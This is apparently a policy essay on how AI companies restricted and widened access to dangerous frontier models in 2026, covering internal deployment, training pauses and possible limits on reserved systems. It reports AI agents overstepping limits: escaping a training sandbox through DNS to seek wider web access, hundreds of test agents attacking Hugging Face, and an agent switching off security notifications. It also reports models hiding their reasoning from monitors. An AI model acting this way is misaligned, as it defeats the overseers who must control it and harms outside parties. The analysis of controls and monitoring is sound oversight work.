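At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that it came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

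Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so it switched both off for everyone. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company inferred that the Amazon findings had prompted it. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying that standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

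On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed blocked (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

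An outside authority had stopped the use of an AI model within hours, which few of the controls on police teams or emergency powers could do. But the order was crude, because it also took Mythos away for two weeks from the defenders it was meant to help. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, attackers could get the abilities that prompted the order elsewhere.

Most of the public evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in resuming sales of its products. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the two-week shutdown may have added little safety. The government has not explained its reasoning in as much detail.

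The dispute produced some new controls. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily someone could learn it. A narrow jailbreak like Amazon's would presumably score low. A later government could use the scale as a written threshold for intervening, although companies with models to sell are helping to write it.

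### Wider access from August to November

On 21 August Anthropic let business customers use Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The customer selects some of its own code, and Mythos scans it and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. A person must approve each repair. Customers cannot type their own instructions to Mythos, so they cannot simply ask it for a way to exploit the flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that restricting the output in this way makes misuse much less likely.

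This is a stronger limit than a rule about purpose, because the product offers no way to ask for anything else. A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker, so much of the protection depends on customers scanning only code they own.

Anthropic released new versions on 1 September, again in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was available to everybody and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, describes them as two configurations of one model.

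Anthropic made the biggest change to Mythos access on 6 October, when it stopped choosing partners one by one and began accepting applications. Its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Handling incidents, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's defences | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
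| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The Glasswing partners moved to Specialized Access, where US officials help review each new application. Defense Access is much easier to get. In April a handful of the world's largest companies headed the list of users, but six months later an independent researcher could apply with an ordinary paid plan, a government identity document and a description of their security work.

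But Mythos no longer works the same way for every user, because Anthropic adjusts what it blocks by access tier. People with Defense Access, for example, can confirm that a flaw is real but may not get help developing an attack. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and election interference in every tier.

The programme is a form of prior approval, but Anthropic approves each user once rather than each use. A hospital that worked this way would decide which doctors may prescribe a last-resort antibiotic and then let them prescribe it as they saw fit. Classifiers and the 30-day records provide some control over what approved users do, although some organisations are exempt from the record-keeping. Anthropic also requires approved organisations to attest that they meet certain security standards. It has not published how many applicants it turns down.

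By mid-November the pair had reached version 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a starting price of $8 per million input tokens, the fragments of text companies charge for. Mythos Preview cost $25 after the free credits ran out, so the price fell 68% in about seven months. A lower price reduces C in the rule B > C + p × L, so jobs that were not worth the money in April may be worth it now.

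The same source reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking test, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 was also slightly ahead on a second test, CVE Rediscovery, by 81.3% to 78.3%. Yet Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

These are Anthropic's own measurements, and two tests do not cover everything a hacker does. But they suggest that the company's everyday model now has about as much hacking ability as the restricted model it released on 1 September. The safeguards keep ordinary users from that ability. In most applications, Fable 5.2 still passes flagged hacking requests to the older Opus 4.8, because an unblocked Opus 5.5 would give users the help that the safeguards are meant to withhold.

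### OpenAI's Critical models

OpenAI also vets some users. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders models, such as GPT-5.4-Cyber, that refuse fewer security requests. As Axios noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm without access may fall behind one that has it, which gives the industry a reason to press for wider admission.

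OpenAI rates the danger of its models under its Preparedness Framework. In cybersecurity, a model gets the top rating, Critical, if it could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The first version, from December 2023, allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated High or lower, and to release it only if that risk was Medium or lower. The April 2025 version required OpenAI to halt development of a model rated Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

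OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out a Critical rating for its unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model if that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity, and OpenAI began releasing it two days later. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while vetted defenders could request fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

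The release did not clearly breach either version of OpenAI's framework. The 2023 rules were based on the risk left after safeguards, so OpenAI could have released a very dangerous model if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to Medium. The 2025 rules allowed work to continue once adequate controls existed, and OpenAI did pause some work and strengthen its controls. But OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had met it. The release came less than four weeks after the first warning, so "halt" turned out to be less demanding than it sounds.

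OpenAI then dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters. The problem was the model's own behaviour rather than misuse by customers, so blocking users' hacking requests would not have solved it.

OpenAI launched its next models less than two months later, on 17 November, according to Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was for difficult professional work, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol was for daily tasks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI released publicly with a High rating for its ability to speed up AI development.

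Subscribers to several paid plans could use both models from the first day. On 23 November OpenAI began adding a conversational model based on Sol to ordinary ChatGPT for paying users, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026). OpenAI went from its first Critical model to one meant for everyday tasks in eleven weeks.

OpenAI now responds to a Critical rating with stricter monitoring and more filters, and evidently no longer treats the rating as a reason to keep a model out of routine use. The company reported large gains in GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to find and exploit software flaws and added filters for some security requests, according to Realitatea's *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). It was also working to extend Daybreak to more verified specialists.

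This may be safe if the filters are good enough, but it is a large change. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating once meant that the company might have to stop work.

### Google's Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model on 30 September 2026 and at first restricted who could use it, according to Business Today. By mid-November, competitors were measuring themselves against another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google sold to developers. Carbon's sale does not show that Google has opened Argon to more users, but it does mean that Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, can earn money from one capable model while limiting access to another.

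A company may restrict a model at launch for safety, because it is short of computing power, or to run an ordinary trial with early customers. Argon therefore adds little to the evidence on whether rare use becomes routine until Google makes clear what would have to change before it widens access.

### Commercial pressure or planned widening

On one reading, this is drift under commercial pressure. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic Boosts Project Glasswing To 150 Organizations In 15 Countries*, Anthropic filed confidentially for a public share sale shortly before it expanded Glasswing in June, after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. A public product earns much more than a programme that gives 50 partners free credits. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad.

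OpenAI had similar reasons to hurry. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that by November, Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Gemini 4 Carbon had beaten Astra on an independent index and launched at a lower price. OpenAI responded with a better model and cut Astra's price by 20%. Such competition raises B in the decision rule.

On the other reading, the companies widened access according to plan as their safeguards improved. Anthropic announced the goal in April, before there was any public version to defend. It tried the blocks on weaker models first, then accepted drawbacks that a company interested only in sales would have avoided, such as annoying programmers with false alarms and keeping business customers' data for 30 days. It also announced each step, so the widening does not fit Koops's sense of function creep well.

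There was also a defensive reason to move quickly. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. If so, defenders who got the tools late would have less time to repair their software. This supports giving Mythos to more defenders, but it is a much weaker reason to sell Fable for everyday tasks such as spreadsheets.

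Anthropic's plan explains the direction of its changes better than pressure does, since the company had said from the start where it intended to end up. Competition probably explains some of the pace, particularly the week between "yet to develop" and "robust enough". OpenAI's record is harder to explain as a plan, because its framework had treated a Critical rating as a reason to stop until certain conditions were met, and the company decided for itself when they were. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that commercial pressure alone doesn't explain what happened, because the company gave up a finished product while competitors were gaining on it.

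A plan to widen access can still produce drift. The two readings disagree about whether the safeguards or the market set the timing.

Written, numerical release conditions would help show whether safeguards or market pressure determine when a company releases a model. The company could state before testing how many hours of expert attack a model must withstand, and an outside body such as the AISI could publish whether it did. If the company delayed release whenever a model failed, the safeguards would be determining the timing. If it lowered the number after a failure, or launched within days of a competitor regardless of the results, that would suggest market pressure was.

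The classifiers' error rates would be just as informative. Anthropic says it has since substantially reduced false alarms on biology requests to Fable 5. This could mean that the classifiers have become better at telling safe requests from dangerous ones, or that the company has made them less strict. To find out which, independent testers would need to run the same set of harmful requests against each version and report how many got through. If the newer version let through no more than the older one, the drop in false alarms would be a real improvement.

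A breakdown of Anthropic's 30-day records by type of work could show whether approved users of the restricted versions of Mythos mostly repair software or increasingly use it as a general assistant. The company could also publish how many applicants it rejects in each tier and how often it withdraws access. If the rejection rate fell while applications rose, the cause could be better applicants or looser screening, so auditors would also need to read a sample of the application files.

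## AI companies' own use of models they have not released

Application forms, blocked answers and access tiers apply to customers. A company's own staff can use a model before any customer does, and they sometimes use models that are never released. *Internal deployment* is an AI company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can use it.

Anthropic often uses at least one of its withheld models internally, rather than keeping it for emergencies. In August 2026 it published a risk report describing "Model 2", which it had no plans to release. Its staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, generating data and multi-step tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

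Anthropic withheld Model 2 from customers, but it did not reserve the model for emergencies or promise to use it rarely, so this is not a case of rare use becoming routine. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, so danger may not be the reason it withheld this one.

### Why the incentive is strongest inside the company

A model that can write code and run experiments helps its owner build a better model, which then helps build the next one. In the rule B > C + p × L, this makes B unusually large. C is also low, because the company doesn't have to vet its own staff the way it vets customers, and outsiders seldom see the use, so they can't criticise it.

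Suppose two companies each need 12 months to develop a new model. One uses its latest model internally and works 25% faster, so it finishes in 9.6 months. If the new model speeds up the work by another 25%, the one after that takes 7.7 months. That company has two new models after about 17 months, while a rival that doesn't use its models internally needs 24.

These figures are invented, and the real effect is uncertain. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributes the company's fast progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and less to automation. But he reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models, and he thinks it could produce a rush of fundamental advances as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to help with safety research, though probably not fast enough to let developers use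 the full speed-up.

### How much work the models do

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude, under human supervision, had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

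Both figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to make the ratings behind the second. Claude can write a large share of the code without speeding up research by the same proportion. If writing code took 40% of a researcher's time and Claude did it all instantly, the researcher would work only about 1.7 times as fast. Both figures cover Claude in general, so they don't show how much of the work an unreleased model did. Even heavy use of Mythos 5 is partly use of a public model, because customers have it as Fable 5.

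An accident in July 2026 gave outsiders some evidence of how many agents a company can run at once. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test, supposedly isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Because the agents weren't doing staff's everyday work, their number is evidence of capacity more than of routine use.

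Outsiders can check the models' mathematics more easily. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a research version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Exame (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, and its mathematical library Mathlib said they had verified it. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove results for hundreds of other problems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Pachocki writes that OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year before a newer model began solving them one after another.

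This resembles the proof-writing AI that Yudkowsky and Soares considered. Checking a proof protects people from a false theorem, but not from what the model does while it looks for the proof or from what else staff ask it to do. None of these problems was an emergency, however valuable the results are.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies have sometimes stopped work on their models because of risk. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had halted internal use of a long-running model and later resumed it with monitoring.

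OpenAI introduced a longer list of restrictions in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the main reasons as the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical rating in cybersecurity. The company paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company also held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August.

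Each run could resume only if it met OpenAI's new safety requirements. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff would have to wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. As with the release of Astra, OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

The next pause followed a search exercise on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent in training had to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. It was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tested its network access and found a way to reach a public chatbot through DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. After the chatbot correctly told it the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, four of them about ways to get wider access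 to the web.

OpenAI had written a *safety case* for its training, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk was acceptable. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring did raise an alert, but the training run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it was meant to stop. They halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

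OpenAI then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models. It also stopped staff from letting those models act through tools, which affected internal deployment. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system again to look for others. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, and OpenAI abandoned training of the model from the faulty run.

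Anthropic has also paused some of its work. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. At the end of August it reported that it had then stopped external hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. To strengthen security, it later delayed one recent model's *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports this delay but not its length.

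These pauses are evidence of restraint, because each company lost time while its rivals kept working. But the losses were fairly small. Eleven days is 3% of a year. The main pauses also followed an incident or a warning sign, and the companies meant them to be temporary, like the cuts police chiefs made to SWAT deployments after a shooting. They show that a company will stop after a scare, which is easier than giving up a useful model that has caused no trouble.

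Some of the changes outlasted the pauses. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The Control Room would have removed only part of September's delay, because a person still has to decide to give the order.

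### OpenAI's rules of 18 November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before the model moves from one to the next.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | Training the model to behave as intended, limits on its access, live monitoring |
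| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | Training the model to behave as intended, limits built into the product |

Reviewing a model before internal deployment is important because a company that checks it only before public release may by then have been using it for months. The review is a form of prior approval that covers a whole stage of use, so once a model passes, employees don't need a new review for each task.

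When a model moves from research to internal deployment, employees can also connect it to more of the internet and the company's messages, code and internal computer systems. OpenAI monitors all internal uses that involve tools, but monitoring can fail in ordinary ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, the chat service the company uses. The agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off.

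The rules are vague about who decides whether staff may use an unreleased model. OpenAI writes that its judgements "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has since been revising, the advisory group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board committee oversees leadership's decisions. The people who decide therefore run the company that benefits from staff using the model.

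Safety cases could make these decisions stricter by requiring the company to write down its assumptions. In September this made the failure easy to identify, because one of the written assumptions had proved false. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour nobody predicted. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment. The November rules extend the safety review to internal deployment, and outside assessors have agreed to examine some of the models used internally.

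OpenAI uses evidence from its researchers' daily work with a model to help decide on training and release, because a model may recognise an artificial test and behave differently in it. A company that kept a model switched off until an emergency would have much less of this evidence. But some of the evidence arrives only after employees start giving the model real access, so the first review has to rely on weaker evidence than the second. OpenAI also warns that what it learns from its own researchers may not hold for other users.

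### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise and relies instead on published safety plans and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

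One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops while others continue may only let a less careful one take the lead. But a company loses least by pausing when it is far ahead, so the new policy removes the obligation to pause in a close race, when a company is most tempted to take risks. If every company adopted the same policy, at most one would have to pause at any time. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

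The risk reports have some value. In the August report, Anthropic told the public about Model 2 and raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Unlike NASA's engineers, who came to see a known danger as smaller, Anthropic judged that the danger had grown, yet it did not slow development broadly.

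Like Maryland's reporting law on SWAT teams, a risk report discloses use without limiting it. It could still embarrass a company into stopping. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training that summer, months after it had dropped the promise, so the promise was not necessary for a short pause. It is not yet known whether Anthropic would accept a long pause without it.

### The debate over keeping models internal

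On 24 November 2026 Axios published *AI employees sound alarm*, based on interviews with more than two dozen people who knew about discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some described unreleased models that hid how they reached their answers, or gave misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had found the models difficult or impossible to control, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

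The companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratory, stop training more advanced ones, or offer a model's abilities only through particular business, scientific and mathematical products. Neither company had announced any of these as a policy for its next generation of models. Axios's sources were anonymous and gave it no measurements, so it is hard to judge how often models hide their reasoning. Pachocki's post lends the Axios report some support, since he expects the main methods of checking a model's behaviour to get less reliable as models improve.

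Keeping a model internal would reduce some dangers. Customers could not misuse it, and attackers would have no public version to jailbreak. The company could still use it to do mathematics or repair software, and perhaps share the results.

Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Two incidents in 2026 support this. The attack on Hugging Face and the escape through DNS both happened during OpenAI's own tests and training, so a ban on public release would not have prevented either. The UK's AI Security Institute also warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

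Internal deployment can also put a misaligned model in a very powerful position, with access to the code and computers that the company uses to build its successor. Few customers could give it that access. If the model has a hidden flaw that needs only one good opportunity to cause harm, keeping it from millions of customers while letting it work on that code may remove the less dangerous opportunities and leave a more dangerous one. Fewer outsiders would also be using the model and noticing its faults.

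An internal-only rule might even speed up development. The computing power that would have served customers could go to research instead, and the model would still help to build the next one. But the company would lose sales and might eventually have less money to spend. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It now has public shareholders who would bear that cost, and on the day of the Axios report its shares fell below their IPO price.

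Keeping a model internal therefore works well against misuse by customers but poorly against the danger that its own developers can't control it. To address that danger, the company would have to restrict what its staff do with the model, or not train it.

### Pachocki's common limit

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that many people at the AI companies think their company can't safely slow down alone. Two days before the November report, Pachocki proposed that the companies agree on limits to development. A company would not go past a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Such a limit would apply to internal models too, because it depends on what a company has trained, whether or not the company sells it.

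He suggests basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it did not see in training and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. GPT-3.5, the basis for the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, which is its own internal code. Assuming natural logarithms, as in the formula, that score equals the uncertainty of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. The model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76, equivalent to about 2.1 tokens. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what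 they will be.

This uncertainty is a good reason to set a limit in advance. A general measure such as perplexity might show that a model is about to gain abilities nobody has thought to test, whereas a test for hacking can only detect hacking. But perplexity can miss large advances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step, which made them far more capable without improving this score. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and wants the limits to use other measurements as well.

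The scores are also hard to compare between companies, because each trains on different data and tests on different text. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, and that researchers at Google DeepMind added that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. Testing every model on the same secret text would remove part of the difference. It is harder to agree on the first limit and on what a company must achieve before it may go further. Pachocki did not name a number or a date, and OpenAI's next internal model was already ahead of GPT-6.2 on his measure.

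## Limits that could be placed on a reserved AI system

Pachocki's common limit requires several companies to agree. An operator with one dangerous model can restrict its own use of that model, or accept outside restrictions, without waiting for rivals. Nobody has yet tested most of these limits on a reserved AI system, so judging them depends largely on arithmetic, experience in other fields and how easily the operator could get around them.

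### Fewer tools and narrower permissions

An operator can start by limiting what the system can access. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a "playbook" for preventing people from losing control of AI. The playbook covers a system's *deployment context* (its task and where it runs), its *affordances* (the resources it can act through, such as an email account) and its *permissions* (what it may do with them). For example, an AI with access to a social media site might be permitted to read posts but not publish them. The operator should grant only what the task requires, after considering what else the system could do with it.

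Researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape control, or at what level, but an operator can decide today whether a system gets an email account. Stix and colleagues chose these three for that reason. They treat critical infrastructure, military work and AI research as high-stakes settings, and would rule out some deployments altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. The risk within a setting also depends on the task, so an AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.

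Suppose malicious software is spreading through a hospital network. The operator could let its reserved model read the network's logs and propose repairs, but not install them, create accounts or connect to anything outside. If the model made a mistake, it could do little damage directly. But a person would have to approve each repair, and the attack might spread faster than people can review them. So the operator would need to prepare a wider set of permissions in advance, limited to the affected network.

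Whoever administers the system can undo limits set in software in minutes. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) mention in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by removing a few lines of code. They could do this because they had the whole program. An operator that holds its own model has the same access.

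Stix and colleagues expect operators to loosen these limits over time because wider permissions make a system more profitable. A very capable system might also persuade its users to grant it more permissions. They recommend reviewing the limits at set intervals, though each review also gives operators a chance to relax them. They argue that some AI system will eventually have enough access and ability for a single malfunction to cause a loss of control, and that a malfunction is very likely if the system stays in use long enough.

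That argument is theoretical and has no probability attached to it. It is also weaker for a system that runs a few days a year and so has far fewer chances to malfunction, unless the fault is a hidden flaw that needs only one chance.

### A key split among five holders

A trained model consists of *weights*, a long list of numbers. An operator can encrypt the weights and split the key among several people, so that none of them can unlock the model alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key like this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

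For a three-of-five split, take a parabola whose height at x = 0 is the key, and give each holder one point on it. If the key is 7 and the curve is y = x² + 2x + 7, the first three holders get the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 15 and 22. Three points fix a parabola, and here the holders can recover the key as 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points fit a parabola for every possible key. (Real systems use huge numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that two holders learn nothing at all.)

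The holders might be a company director, a board member, a government cyber agency, an outside testing institute and a retired judge. Suppose each answers an emergency call within an hour 90% of the time and has a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper request.

| Holders required | Enough answer within an hour | Enough wrongly agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
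| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

A three-of-five rule is a good compromise given these invented figures. It fails to produce a key in time in about one emergency in 120, and it lets through a similar share of improper requests.

The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the holders decide independently. In a crisis they would all hear the same frightening briefing, probably from the operator, and might all consent because of it. If three of the holders work for the operator, the operator needs nobody else's consent.

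Spare copies are a bigger weakness. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on many chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to outsiders that a developer has deleted every copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI, but the problem doesn't depend on that view.

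Splitting a key among several parties restrains an operator only if outsiders monitor it from the end of training and the hardware runs the model without giving it the unlocked weights. Otherwise the operator can keep a copy after the first emergency. The lock would then offer little protection, just as the early Minuteman locks offered little against crews who already had the code.

### A fixed budget of uses

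An operator could also accept a limit on the number of uses, say 20 a year. Each ordinary job would then leave one fewer for emergencies. In the invented figures used earlier, an emergency use saved 5,000 and cost 120, a net gain of 4,880. If using the system for office work creates a 10% chance of having no uses left in an emergency, the cost of that work rises by 10% of that gain, or 488. The minimum value that justifies an ordinary job, which had fallen to 15, would rise to 503, so a job worth 60 would no longer be worthwhile.

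Unlike most other limits, the budget would work even on staff who no longer believe the system is dangerous. But it would weaken towards the end of the year, when any remaining uses are about to expire. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017), by the economists Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney, reports a similar pattern in American government purchasing, where agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the financial year as in an average week before it. The operator could avoid such a rush by carrying unused uses forward, up to a cap.

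The number of uses is also a poor measure of how much the system does, because one "use" could mean a thousand copies running for a month. A limit on computing time is better. For example, a budget of 1,000 chip-hours would let 100 chips run for ten hours. An outsider, such as a cloud company, would have to measure the computing time, and the model would have to run only on the chips being measured. Barnett notes that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so an unmeasured copy would be easy to hide.

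The main danger in an emergency is that the system's allotted time will run out. The key holders could release more, but each extension would make the next one easier to justify.

### Triggers and permissions that expire

"Urgent cyber defence" is a weak trigger because the operator can nearly always find a case that qualifies. A stricter trigger might require a national cyber agency to confirm that an attack is disrupting a hospital, power or water network, and require responders to have tried the best public model for two hours. The operator can't easily produce such an event itself, unlike the police departments that went looking for drug cases. The second condition tests whether the reserved model offers a real benefit over the next best tool.

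These limits would delay use of the system by two hours and prevent its use in some emergencies that nobody foresaw. An attack on the banking system, for example, would not meet this trigger, however serious it was. The operator would then be tempted to stretch the wording, and the stretched version would become the new rule. It would be safer to let four of the five key holders approve an unlisted emergency and publish their reason.

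Permission to use the system should also expire, perhaps after 24 hours. An expiry date does little if the person who holds a power can renew it by issuing a notice, as presidents have done, so someone else should have to approve each extension. The system's access should end automatically at the deadline, because otherwise someone would have to notice the expiry and cut it off. An automatic cut-off could leave a network half repaired, much as the handover between antibiotic orders interrupted some patients' treatment. Reviewers could reduce that risk by starting to consider an extension several hours before the deadline.

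An operator can escape both limits by rewriting them. Requiring a 90-day wait before any change takes effect would stop the operator from doing so in the middle of a crisis, when it would be most tempted.

### Published counts and evaluators inside the company

Publishing each use and its reason would barely hinder an emergency response, because the operator could do it afterwards and leave out details that might help an attacker. But Maryland's police did not send out SWAT teams less often when they had to report the numbers, and the FBI's count left out all of its filter searches. An outsider would need to read the system's own logs, with a definition of "use" that includes tests, drills and automated work.

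In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Outside assessors have since agreed to examine some of OpenAI's internal models. Such promises can differ greatly in which models and logs evaluators may see, whom they may tell, who pays them and whether they can stop anything.

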